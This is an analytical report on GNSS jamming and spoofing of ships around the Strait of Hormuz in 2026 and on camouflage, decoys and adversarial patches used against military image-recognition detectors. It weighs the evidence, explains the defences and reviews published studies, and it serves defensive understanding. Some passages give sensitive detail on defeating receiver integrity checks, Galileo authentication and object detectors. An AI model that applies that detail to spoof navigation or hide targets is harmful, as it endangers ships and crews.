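Within days of the war's start on 28 February, analysts at the tracking service Starboard Maritime Intelligence had reported widespread navigation problems, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation*. Windward's *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* reported ships shown on the map at airports and at a nuclear power plant. For its press release *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, Pole Star Global, which sells ship tracking, looked for implausible jumps and disappearances. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) cites a tally by the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a multinational service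 that advises merchant ships. For June, The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert witness at a UK parliamentary hearing.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starboard, in The Insider | First days of the war | Civilian ships with navigation problems | At least 1,000 |
| Lloyd's List | From 28 February to about 2 March | Different cargo ships appearing off UAE ports | 655 ships, 1,735 events |
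| Windward | One 24-hour period at the start of the war | Vessels with GPS or AIS interference | More than 1,100 |
| Windward | 7 March | Vessels with GPS interference | More than 1,650 |
| JMIC, in Schuler | 24 hours to 10 March | Disruption events, from open sources and ships' reports | More than 600 |
| Pole Star Global | From 5 March | Ships with suspicious position anomalies, out of 3,396 | 231 |
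| Expert witness, in The National | June, per day | Ships jammed in the Strait of Hormuz | 970 |

These numbers do not form a trend because they were counted in different ways. Lloyd's List counts events lasting three to four hours, and the average ship had more than two. Pole Star found anomalies in about 7% of the ships it followed, while Windward's figure for a single day equals nearly half of Pole Star's whole sample, so the two companies must have used different tests or covered different waters. Windward's own figures are also inconsistent, since it elsewhere gives the 1,100 vessels as the total for the first two weeks. Comparisons within one count are safer, and the Lloyd's List count shows that interference rose quickly, from 350 incidents on the first day to 672 on 2 March.

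The false positions also formed different patterns on the map. On 10 March, Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) reported at least a dozen clusters, some with more than 200 vessels. The same day, MarineTraffic described ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates that falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Anyone counting crossings could have mistaken this for a rush to leave the Gulf.

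In May about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). They reported speeds of nearly 50 knots but did not leave the area. A counterfeit navigation signal that imitates a receiver moving in a circle would fit both observations, because ships that report at different moments would appear at different points on the circle. No measurements of the signals are public, so this explanation is a guess.

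By 7 August, reports of interference had fallen from their March peak, and UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) described missiles and drones as the greater concern. Part of the fall may be due to ships crossing the strait without transmitting AIS, since those ships broadcast no false positions that could be counted. In the week of that report, AIS showed only 39 full transits, roughly 4% of the pre-war average.

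The interference has continued. On 24 September JMIC (2026) described it as recurring. On 12 November JMIC reported that it had increased in the Arabian Gulf (Persian Gulf), persisted in the strait and remained a credible concern in the Gulf of Oman. Five days later The National, without naming a source, put the Gulf's share of recorded GPS jamming worldwide at 98%. That figure is hard to believe, given that Windward put the share at 57% in late 2025 and has observed persistent jamming at all of Russia's oil export ports.

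### Who was transmitting

No state had acknowledged responsibility when Jacobs wrote about the interference early in the war. The National's report in November calls Iran the primary instigator, and Iran has jammed foreign ships and drones before. But Starboard's analysts told The Insider that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be interfering with signals as well, because false or missing GNSS signals can throw satellite-guided weapons off target. Jacobs reports a similar suspicion about American forces, which probably protect their bases and ships the same way.

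The location of the affected ships does not show who was transmitting the false signals. Lloyd's List counted about 600 incidents off the Emirates and just over 80 off Iran. The difference might mean that the transmitters were Emirati, that they were Iranian and aimed across the water, or merely that most ships were at anchor off the Emirates. Some of the positions in such a count may themselves be false.

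Locating a transmitter requires measuring its signal. In Ukraine, the American technologist Sean Gorman and his team located jammers by flying smartphones on drones and recording the strength of satellite signals. Iran's airspace was closed, so he turned to radar satellites, whose images can show traces of interference. A Danish research system called SAT-JAM also maps interference from orbit. However, it works with about 40 days of data at a time and cannot locate individual jammers, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

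If a coast guard's own side is sending false signals to protect a base, the coast guard could learn the hours and area in advance and set its software to treat positions there as unreliable, but it would get no such notice from an enemy. If several states transmit false signals without telling each other, each corrupts the others' maps, and perhaps its own.

### Two accidents in 2025

False positions can also put ships in physical danger. The Royal Institute of Navigation says that at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 were linked to GNSS interference, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). The evidence for such a link is rather different in the two best-known cases.

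On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship bound for Jeddah, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. UKMTO had relayed several ships' reports of interference there the day before. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Steve Bomgardner of Pole Star Global reviewed the data and concluded that fake signals had given the crew a false position. Windward had reached the same conclusion. Neither company conducted an official inquiry, and the trade magazine Inside GNSS noted that MSC did not publicly confirm the cause. The AIS record shows that the ship broadcast false positions, but not which instruments the officer on watch was looking at.

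While the ship sat on the shoal, one public tracking site showed it on Airport Road, south of Port Sudan, and another showed it in the Nubian Desert, 250 kilometres from the nearest coast (VesselTracker, 2025).

The evidence that interference played a part is weaker for the collision of 17 June 2025, when the supertanker Front Eagle turned sharply to the right and hit the tanker Adalynn off the Emirates. Both ships caught fire. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* documents interference with Front Eagle's position earlier in its voyage. Frontline, which operates Front Eagle, called the collision a navigational incident, and the Emirati energy ministry's preliminary finding was a misjudgement aboard one of the vessels, according to Baird Maritime's *Navigational error caused tanker collision near Hormuz, UAE says*. The ministry drew no link to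 interference. Shipping Australia (2025) reported that the ministry's technical investigation was still under way that week.

Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* suggests two possible explanations for the turn. An autopilot steering by GPS may have followed a false position, or the two crews may have turned into each other while each tried to avoid the other. The article says that interference "unquestionably played a role" but that nobody has determined how large a role.

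Windward estimates that interference affected about 1,000 vessels in the region between 12 and 15 June. When interference is that common, finding it on a ship that later collided is weak evidence that it caused the collision. If 80% of ships there had interference, for example, finding it on the Front Eagle would raise the odds that it caused the collision by a factor of at most 1.25.

### Tests inside the receiver

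A receiver that tracks eight satellites has eight equations for four unknowns, so it can check whether the pseudoranges are consistent. If one of them is wrong by three kilometres, no position fits all eight, and the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn until the rest agree. This works well against a faulty satellite but does not detect coherent spoofing, because the spoofer calculates all eight pseudoranges from the same false position, so they are consistent.

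False signals are harder to keep consistent when a receiver tracks more than one satellite constellation. If the spoofer imitates only GPS, a receiver that also tracks Galileo gets two different positions and can raise an alarm. A ship that receives only the old GPS signal cannot make this comparison.

Signal strength can also reveal spoofing. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a ship one kilometre from a transmitter receives 100 times as much power as a ship ten kilometres away. A signal strong enough to capture the distant ship's receiver will be suspiciously strong at the near one. This makes wide-area interference, such as that seen in the Gulf, easier to detect than an attack on one ship at a known distance, where the spoofer can match the expected power much more closely.

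The direction of arrival is harder to fake. Real satellite signals come from different parts of the sky, while counterfeits from one antenna all come from one direction, usually near the horizon. A controlled reception pattern antenna compares the signal's arrival at several elements and can reduce its sensitivity towards the interference. A cheaper method needs only two ordinary receivers, one at the bow and one at the stern. With real signals, they compute positions perhaps 200 metres apart, but with counterfeits from a single antenna, both compute the same position. A spoofer can imitate the spread of real satellites with several transmitters, but has to place them around the target and synchronise them.

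The receiver's clock can also reveal the moment of capture. Signals from a transmitter 30 kilometres away take 100 microseconds to arrive, so the computed clock error suddenly jumps by about that much unless the spoofer compensates for the distance. The spoofer cannot compensate for a whole fleet at once, since every ship is at a different distance. But a period of jamming beforehand makes the jump harder to detect. If the rate of the receiver's clock is uncertain by one part in a million, then after 100 seconds without satellites the expected time is uncertain by 100 microseconds, about as much as the jump.

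ClassNK, the Japanese society that certifies ships, revised its safety guidelines on 20 October to cover systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew. The warning helps those on the bridge, but everyone else still sees the broadcast position because an AIS report has no field for reporting suspected spoofing.

### Sensors that need no satellites

An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up from the last known position. No outside radio signal can alter what it measures, but its errors grow. Over the first minutes, a constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about

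½ × a × t²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts an inertial position estimate off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Checking satellite positions against that estimate would reveal a sudden move to an airport 30 kilometres away but could miss a false drift of 50 metres over ten minutes, which helps an attacker who moves the position gradually. Systems from the Australian company Advanced Navigation can correct the growing inertial error by comparing camera images with satellite maps or by measuring star positions. The company's co-founder Chris Shaw told the BBC that star-mapping is cheap but not very accurate. Over open water, a downward-facing camera has no landmarks to match.

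Near a coast, radar is usually the best check on a ship's satellite position. It measures the distance to headlands and buoys, and an officer can lay the radar image over the electronic chart. If the two coastlines are three kilometres apart, the satellite position is wrong. In March the European Union's maritime security centre for the Indian Ocean urged crews in the region to rely more on radar and on what they could see. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency gave similar advice on 1 October and also recommended celestial navigation.

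Radar also depends partly on GNSS. Humphreys notes that GPS synchronises onboard clocks and radar equipment. The European centre reported that the disruptions had also affected communications and radar. A radar can still measure the distance to a headland, but if a system attaches a GNSS position and time to the radar's detections before sending them to headquarters, a spoofer can change both values.

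### Galileo's authenticated message

Galileo, the European system, lets receivers check that its navigation data are genuine. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, has been operational since July 2025 and is free, but needs a receiver that supports it. Each satellite sends its data with a short tag that it could only have calculated with a secret key. About 30 seconds later, it publishes the key. The receiver then repeats the calculation and compares the tags.

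A forger can't use a key once it is published to make a tag the receiver will accept, because the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the key became public. The receiver also checks that each new key belongs to a chain whose starting point is digitally signed. A tag has 40 bits, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

The method protects against spoofing only if the receiver already has the time, accurate to within about 30 seconds, from a source other than the signal it is checking. If someone has set the receiver's clock back by a few minutes, a forger can make valid tags with keys that are already public but that the receiver still treats as secret.

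Even with a correct clock, the service authenticates the satellite's message but not the signal's travel time. A repeater can pick up real signals in one place and retransmit them with their genuine tags, so they pass the check. A ship that accepts the rebroadcast computes the position of the repeater's receiving antenna, because the path from that antenna to the ship adds the same delay to every signal. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately can produce other false positions.

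A rebroadcast signal always arrives later than the original, so a receiver with an accurate enough clock can detect it. The shorter the delay, the more accurate the clock must be. A clock whose rate is uncertain by one part in 100 million gains a microsecond of uncertainty every 100 seconds, equivalent to a 300-metre detour. Atomic clocks do far better, but few merchant ships carry one. The military GPS signal, M-code, encrypts the ranging code so that outsiders cannot generate it in advance, but merchant ships have no access to M-code. None of these protections keeps a receiver working when a jammer overpowers the signal.

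### When the time is wrong

Fusion software relies on the GNSS timestamps that sensors attach to their measurements. If a timestamp is wrong by Δt, the software predicts the track to the wrong moment, and an object with speed v appears displaced by v × Δt. A ten-second error shifts the apparent position of a ship at 12 knots by 62 metres, which hardly matters, but it shifts that of an airliner at 250 metres per second by 2.5 kilometres. The airliner's detection would then fall outside a gate of 0.9 nautical miles, as used in the earlier example, and the software would start a second track for the same aircraft.

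A fast clock can do more damage than a slow one. Suppose a coastal radar's clock runs two minutes ahead and the software always keeps the report with the latest timestamp. For two minutes after each of that radar's reports, the software discards accurate reports from other sensors because they appear older.

Systems that locate a radio transmitter by comparing arrival times at several stations are far more sensitive. An error of 100 microseconds at one station changes the measured difference of distance by 30 kilometres. A spoofer 30 kilometres from that station causes an error of this size unintentionally, because the false signal takes 100 microseconds to reach the station.

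Where a good network exists, a fairly simple remedy is for the headquarters to timestamp every message again on arrival, using a clock that does not depend on local GNSS reception, and compare the two times. A timestamp later than the arrival time is plainly wrong, and a station whose messages are consistently 40 seconds older than those of its neighbours is worth checking. This method can detect errors of seconds but not microseconds, because the network delay varies by more than that, so stations that need microsecond accuracy must have their own stable clocks.

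### Filtering impossible movements

Tracking companies mostly have to work with the AIS messages alone. The easiest test is to divide the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. If a tanker appears to move 20 nautical miles in ten minutes, its speed would have to be 120 knots, so the software can reject the new position. It can also reject positions on land and flag cases where dozens of ships suddenly report the same position.

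Speeds just above 100 knots appear repeatedly in reports from the Gulf. Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* lists the tanker Asprouda at 102.2 knots, though such ships usually travel at about 16, and Pole Star Global reported another tanker at 102. This is probably because 102.2 knots is the highest speed the AIS format can represent, and it stands for any speed at or above that value. A filter should therefore read it as "102.2 knots or more" and not as a measured speed.

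The speed test can fail when the interference ends, because the ship's reported position jumps back to the true one as fast as it jumped away. If the software has accepted the false position in the meantime, perhaps because the ship was silent for a few hours and the move seemed possible, it will reject the first true report as an impossible jump.

MarineTraffic's straight-line tracks needed a different check, which compares a ship's movement with its heading. AIS reports include the heading, the direction the bow points, which normally comes from a gyrocompass rather than satellites. If the reported position moves steadily east while the bow points north-west, something is wrong. MarineTraffic found such mismatches when it replayed the tracks. The energy data company Kpler has set up filters to catch false crossings of the strait and false port calls. Neither company has published how many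 false positions its checks miss or how many true ones they reject.

Filtering out a false position does not reveal the true one. JMIC warned on 15 March that its own counts of passing ships, which come from AIS, might leave out vessels affected by GNSS disruption. If an operational picture also has radar data, its software has a better option than deleting positions. When many ships in one area fail the tests together, it can raise the expected error of every AIS position there, including those that still look normal. Raising the AIS error in the earlier fusion example from 10 metres to 10 kilometres cuts the weight of the broadcast from 99% to about 0.01%, so the fused position comes almost entirely from radar. Where there is no radar coverage, the display would then have to show a circle many kilometres wide instead of a precise position.

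## Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns against image recognition

Radar and cameras can expose a false AIS position because they observe the ship itself. An adversary who cannot tamper with those sensors can still change the scene they record, for instance by laying tyres on a bomber, painting a fake bomber on the tarmac or disguising an explosive boat as a fishing boat.

### How a detector turns pixels into a box

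An image enters the detector as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up, layer after layer. The early layers respond to edges and areas of colour, and the later ones to combinations such as a long fuselage crossed by swept wings. For many locations in the image, the network produces the corners of a box around a possible object, an objectness score (how strongly the pixels indicate an object of any type) and a score for each type of object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and, where several of the remaining boxes overlap, keeps the one with the highest score.

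Many networks compute a score from a total of the evidence, z:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90, and a total of −0.8 gives 0.31. Training adjusts the weights until labelled examples score correctly, but it does not ensure that the model relies on the same evidence a person would. If every bomber in the training images has bare grey wings, those wings may contribute a large part of the total. Covering them removes that part, even though the aircraft's outline hardly changes.

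The score also gives little warning that an image is unlike the training images, because training only corrects scores on the images it uses. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes a test of three models on drone video of a Jeep. None of the models had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times. As in the RAND test, no enemy had tried to fool the model, and the general who described it said it had been trained on the wrong data.

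### Four ways to change the scene

| Method | What the adversary does | Error the adversary wants | Does it also fool people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Covers the object with nets, branches or a shelter | No box | Often |
| Decoy | Puts up a copy of the object | A box where there is no real target | It must, if people review the detections |
| Altered appearance | Leaves the object in view but changes its colours or surface | No box, or the wrong label | Rarely |
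| Adversarial pattern | Adds a printed pattern calculated to lower or change a model's scores | No box, or the wrong label | Rarely, and the pattern may be conspicuous |

Camouflage can cause a recognition system to mislabel an object without hiding it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of military vehicles under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage (material that also works outside visible light). In these mostly close-up photographs, the vehicles usually remain easy to find. It is harder to tell apart types that all have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks once the covering hides the details that distinguish them. On an operational picture, such an error would put the wrong label on a correctly placed symbol.

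The tyres on Russian bombers are the best-known case of altered appearance. Satellite images from August 2023 show a Tu-95 at Engels air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited such an aircraft in a public discussion, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top of its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). The War Zone took this as confirmation that Russia uses the tyres to confuse image matching, whereas The Defense Post (2024) called that a likely aim. In the quoted remarks, Moore describes an effect on software but does not state Russia's motive.

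Image-recognition software may also be inside a missile. Ukraine had received cruise missiles whose infrared seekers compare the scene ahead with stored images, and The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared outline. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* gives a similar explanation for dark paint on Black Sea Fleet warships. These are reasonable inferences from the timing and the type of seeker, but the articles name no missile that missed because of tyres or paint.

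An adversarial pattern differs from tyres in that somebody calculates it. Suppose that 10,000 pixels feed into z with weights that average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Shifting each pixel by just 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the total, reduces z by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

The score falls from 0.90 to 0.31, although a person might notice nothing. A real network is more complicated than one sum but behaves roughly like one for small changes. Nobody can adjust every pixel of a landscape, so physical attacks make much larger changes in a small area, typically on a printed sheet. *VFACamou* (2026), a study of camouflage against drones, points out that people easily notice such patterns. A pattern that defeats the software may therefore attract an analyst's attention, if an analyst looks at the image.

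### Ukraine, and the 60% figure for Maven

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are still camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to the outlet leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk knows the equipment from front-line use, but his estimate is not a test result, and he does not say how many of the missed targets a person would have found in the same video.

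Besides painting bomber silhouettes at Engels, Russia has put a submarine silhouette with a fake sail at a naval base, according to The War Zone, which also reports that Ukraine has used more physical decoys than Russia. The article gives no counts. Even a good count of destroyed decoys would be hard to interpret, because it would not show whether software or a person chose the target, or how many decoys the attacker recognised and ignored.

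Military Times reports that the Maven Smart System identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The outlet attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Maven's recognition models may have changed since.

Military Times uses the figures to support Matviyuk's remark about camouflage, but the conditions it names are weather and visibility. It does not say which objects, sensors or terrain the test covered, or whether the failures were missed objects or wrong labels. A missed vehicle is left out of the picture, while a lorry labelled as a missile launcher adds a false target to it. If the AI and the analysts worked on the same images, the comparison between them is more informative than the 60% alone. People would then have been wrong in about one case in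 six, so an analyst's confirmation is a useful check but far from a guarantee.

### Printed patterns seen from above

Many published attacks insert the pattern into a stored image, but in two studies from 2026, researchers also printed it. In one, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, with full knowledge of its weights. They placed either a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof or long strips on the ground around the car.

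In stored images, the strips worked best, lowering the average objectness score by 86%, compared with 73% for the printed roof sheet. In video taken from about 40 metres up, the roof sheet worked better, reducing the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, compared with between 43% and 75% for the strips. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof pattern being more consistently visible. From a drone at about 60 metres, the score with a roof sheet ranged from 21% to 75% of normal, and the effect was weakest in direct sunlight.

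A lower score hides the car only if it falls below the detection threshold. If the normal score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, a score cut to 34% of normal is still 0.31 and the box stays on the screen, but a score cut to 20% is 0.18 and the box disappears.

Some of the effect may come from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In the stored images, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false boxes, from 56% to 20%, while the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. By this measure, the random pattern achieves about 70% of the optimised pattern's effect, although the optimised pattern has a clearer lead in lowering objectness. The printed tests compare a patterned car with a bare one, so they cannot separate the effect of covering the roof from the effect of optimising the pattern.

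Weather reduced the attack's effect only moderately. With simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light, the roof pattern still lowered objectness by 64%. These conditions alone reduced the detector's precision on cars without any pattern from 56% to 34%.

A camera records less of a pattern's detail from higher up. If one pixel covers g metres of ground, a pattern s metres wide spans s/g pixels. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre pattern spans about 36 pixels. With the same camera at twice the height, it spans 18, and the fine detail averages out. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, included this limit in their optimisation, along with the colours their printer could produce. They measured success in simulation against a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background.

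| Height, seen from nearly overhead | Attacks that succeeded | Viewing angle from the vertical, all heights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 0–10° | 29% |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 20–30° | 17% |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 40–50° | 4% |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 60–70° | 0% |

The decals succeeded in only 3% to 7% of attempts against detectors that draw bounding boxes, and between half and nine tenths of that success also occurred with an unoptimised decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that success rates published without such a control are hard to interpret.

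The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 pairs of photographs at simulated heights within the tested range showed a successful attack. This does not prove that printed decals fail, because at the simulated success rate of 12.1%, 21 straight failures would still happen about 7% of the time. For a true success rate p, the chance of 21 straight failures is (1 − p)²¹, which drops to 5% only when p reaches 13.3%. The one success in the session came at a closer distance, where the simulation also predicts the strongest effect.

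Miniatures are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars for its real-world tests. A model car photographed from the right distance can reproduce the geometry of a drone image, but not the haze, the aircraft's motion or the surface of a full-size vehicle.

### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They assume that one side wants to conceal a valuable asset and that the other searches with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. They reason that an intruder who could alter pixels inside the searcher's network could do far worse damage, so a realistic attacker has to change the physical scene.

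The attacker then needs to know something about the model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a small image classifier that was 73% accurate. An attacker with full knowledge reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one without the training data or the correct design still reduced it to 18%. Secrecy therefore helped only a little in this test, and the main obstacle was physical. Their patterns reduced detection of the Jeep to nearly zero for all three models in stored images, but the printed versions stopped working when the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 metres). Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work against distant surveillance.

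Even if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for software to maintain a track. Zhang and colleagues add that cheaper and simpler tricks often work better, which the Russian tyres seem to support.

The newer experiments support RAND's claim that distance weakens printed patterns, but they do not confirm a limit of 30 metres. Woo and Lee recorded strong effects at 40 metres and some at 60. Shrestha and colleagues also cite an experiment by Du and colleagues in which patterns on and near real cars fooled an overhead detector. Height is only a proxy for the number of pixels on the target. A surveillance aircraft flying far above 30 metres carries a longer lens, and a lens that shows enough detail to identify a vehicle's type will also show the larger features of a pattern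 on its roof.

The 3.3-second calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly through the video. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next hundred. Failures would then cluster when the aircraft changes its angle, with long gaps between clusters.

RAND also considers updating a model often trivial once a specific attack is known, and estimates that a software update takes hours. Moore was less optimistic, warning that if it takes six months to retrain a model for tyres, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. The speed of retraining depends largely on who may label new images and how quickly they can do it. The RAND study also examines only hiding and leaves decoys to later work, so its reassuring conclusion does not apply to them.

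### Patterns on boats

A camera on shore or on a mast views a vessel from the side, often at closer range than a surveillance aircraft. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) showed that a pattern on a wheelhouse could hide a vessel from a detector. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports more successful patterns against detectors of ships in overhead images.

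The latest test concerns port defence against explosive drone boats. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) trained three detectors on about 23,000 images and digitally added patterns to the hulls of drone boats. Patterns designed with knowledge of the model or a closely related one hid 18% to 29% of the boats that the detector had previously found. Against a detector of a different design, they hid 5% to 8%, so keeping the model secret helped much more here than in RAND's small test. Each group had only 33 to 37 images. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points.

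None of the 420 attempts made a detector label a drone boat as a harmless vessel. This is important for ports with radar, where that error would be harder to catch than a missed detection. If a pattern hides the boat from the camera, radar still detects it, and a simple check can raise an alarm about a radar track without a matching camera detection. The same check would not flag a boat labeled as harmless, because its radar track has a matching detection.

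### Defences within the model

Adversarial training adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set, so that the model relies less on the features the attack exploits. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, trained a camera model with 197 adversarial patterns, which made up about 10% of its training data. The model's mean squared error under attack fell by only 22%, and its accuracy on ordinary images dropped slightly.

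Other programs look for the adversarial pattern itself. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* describes two such defences: Ad-YOLO, which adds "patch" to the objects a detector can recognise, and another that uses a separate network to find the pattern and remove it. A detected pattern could also serve as evidence of deception in a shared picture, since an innocent boat has little reason to carry one. However, some of these programs depend on sharp, fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that patterns limited to printable colours and coarse shapes may be harder to isolate, though they did not test this.

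Because a pattern's effect depends on its scale, Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each image and running models trained for different sizes. A pattern is unlikely to fool all of the models, and a person can check any image on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues also tried splitting the training data among three models, so that the operator could replace one if its details leaked. This reduced accuracy under attack from 18% to between 10% and 12%, because each model had less data to learn from.

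Retraining worked well in a simulation of corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send radar pulses straight back. A reflector 30 centimetres wide on each vehicle reduced a radar model's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining restored it to 56%. This shows that retraining can counter a known deception, but a new one requires new examples. If soldiers label those examples, someone must also guard against poisoned training data.

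### Comparing cameras, thermal sensors and radar

It is harder to fool a combination of sensors with one change if they measure different physical properties. A camera records reflected light, so a printed pattern can fool it. A thermal camera records the heat a surface radiates, which depends on the surface's temperature and material. Two inks on the same sheet are usually at about the same temperature, so much of a printed pattern should vanish from the thermal image. Radar responds mainly to shape and to materials such as metal, so a sheet of paper on a steel roof changes the echo very little.

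Walter and colleagues tested this idea at sea with a camera, radar and AIS, though without a thermal sensor. They collected data with an uncrewed boat off Plymouth, in south-west England, and trained a separate detector for each source. The radar and AIS detectors worked on recordings of the navigation display. The software then made three checks on each contact: whether other sources showed it, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as the ship's reported length matched the size of the radar contact. Each check raises or lowers the original score C₀ by a fixed amount:

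C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃

Here s is +1 for a passed check and −1 for a failed one, and δ is the size of the adjustment. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1. With an adjustment of 0.3 for each check, a false contact that starts at 0.74 and fails all three ends at 0. If it passes one and fails two, it ends at 0.44.

The abstract reports loss reductions of up to 35% for perturbations (changes spread across an image) and up to 100% for patches and spoofing. Loss here is the squared difference between the score and the correct value (0 for a false contact).

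| Attack | Loss without the checks | Loss with the checks | Reduction | Average score left to the false contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.54 |
| Pattern against the camera only | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0 |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | 0 |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 0.69 |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 0.64 |

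The 35% figure measures the reduction in loss, not the share of attacks that failed. After the perturbation attacks, false contacts still had an average score of 0.54, well above the study's usual detection threshold of 0.3. JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, cut the loss by 61%, but its results varied more and it can erase small, distant boats. The attacker also had to alter the images on their way to the software, which RAND considers unrealistic because someone with that kind of access could do more harm in other ways.

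The 100% result for patterns comes from an attack on the camera alone. No radar echo or AIS message supported the false object, so the checks reduced its score to zero. The situation was similar with one spoofed contact. With three or five, the reduction was much smaller, possibly because false contacts matched one another or lay close to real ones. Walter and colleagues say the defence improves with the number of spoofed contacts, which is true from three to five but not from one to three.

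All these attacks invent contacts, so the study does not measure how well the checks work when someone tries to hide a real ship. The checks can also leave a real ship with a low score. In 300 scenes without an attack, the average error fell, but the largest error was at least 0.77. At least one genuine contact must therefore have ended with a score of 0.23 or lower, below the usual threshold. The software shows the adjusted score to an operator instead of deleting the contact, so the operator has a chance to notice such a mistake.

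### When one decoy fools several sensors

Combining different sensors helps only if at least one of them measures something the decoy lacks. If an airfield holds four real bombers and eight fakes, and a camera model flags 90% of the real bombers and half of the fakes, about 47% of the flagged objects are real. Suppose the operator then adds a radar that also flags 90% of the real bombers.

| Type of fake | Share of fakes that radar flags | Share of objects flagged by both sensors that are real |
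|---|---|---|
| Silhouette painted on the ground | 5% | 94% |
| Full-size copy with a metal frame | 90% | 47% |

Radar is an excellent check against a painted decoy, because a flat silhouette has no body to produce an aircraft's echo. It adds nothing against a metal copy of an aircraft, even if the radar and the camera share no hardware, software or supplier, because both sensors are observing the same well-made object. A heater could extend the deception to a thermal camera.

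Small objects can also pass for large ones. Walter and colleagues consider an attacker who broadcasts a tanker's AIS identity from the position of a buoy, where radar detects a real object. Their size check should catch the mismatch, and they assume that a matching radar contact would be very hard to produce. But according to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector only 30 centimetres wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, so it returns as much energy as a far larger object. A check based on echo strength might therefore accept a buoy fitted with one as a ship, but a check using radar sharp enough to measure length should reject it.

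A drone boat's disguise needs no electronics to deceive both camera and radar. Reifschneider notes that Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships with converted fishing boats and placed dummies aboard. The camera detects a fishing boat, and radar detects an object in the same place. Both detections are accurate but incomplete, so checking that the object appears on both sensors does not expose the disguise.

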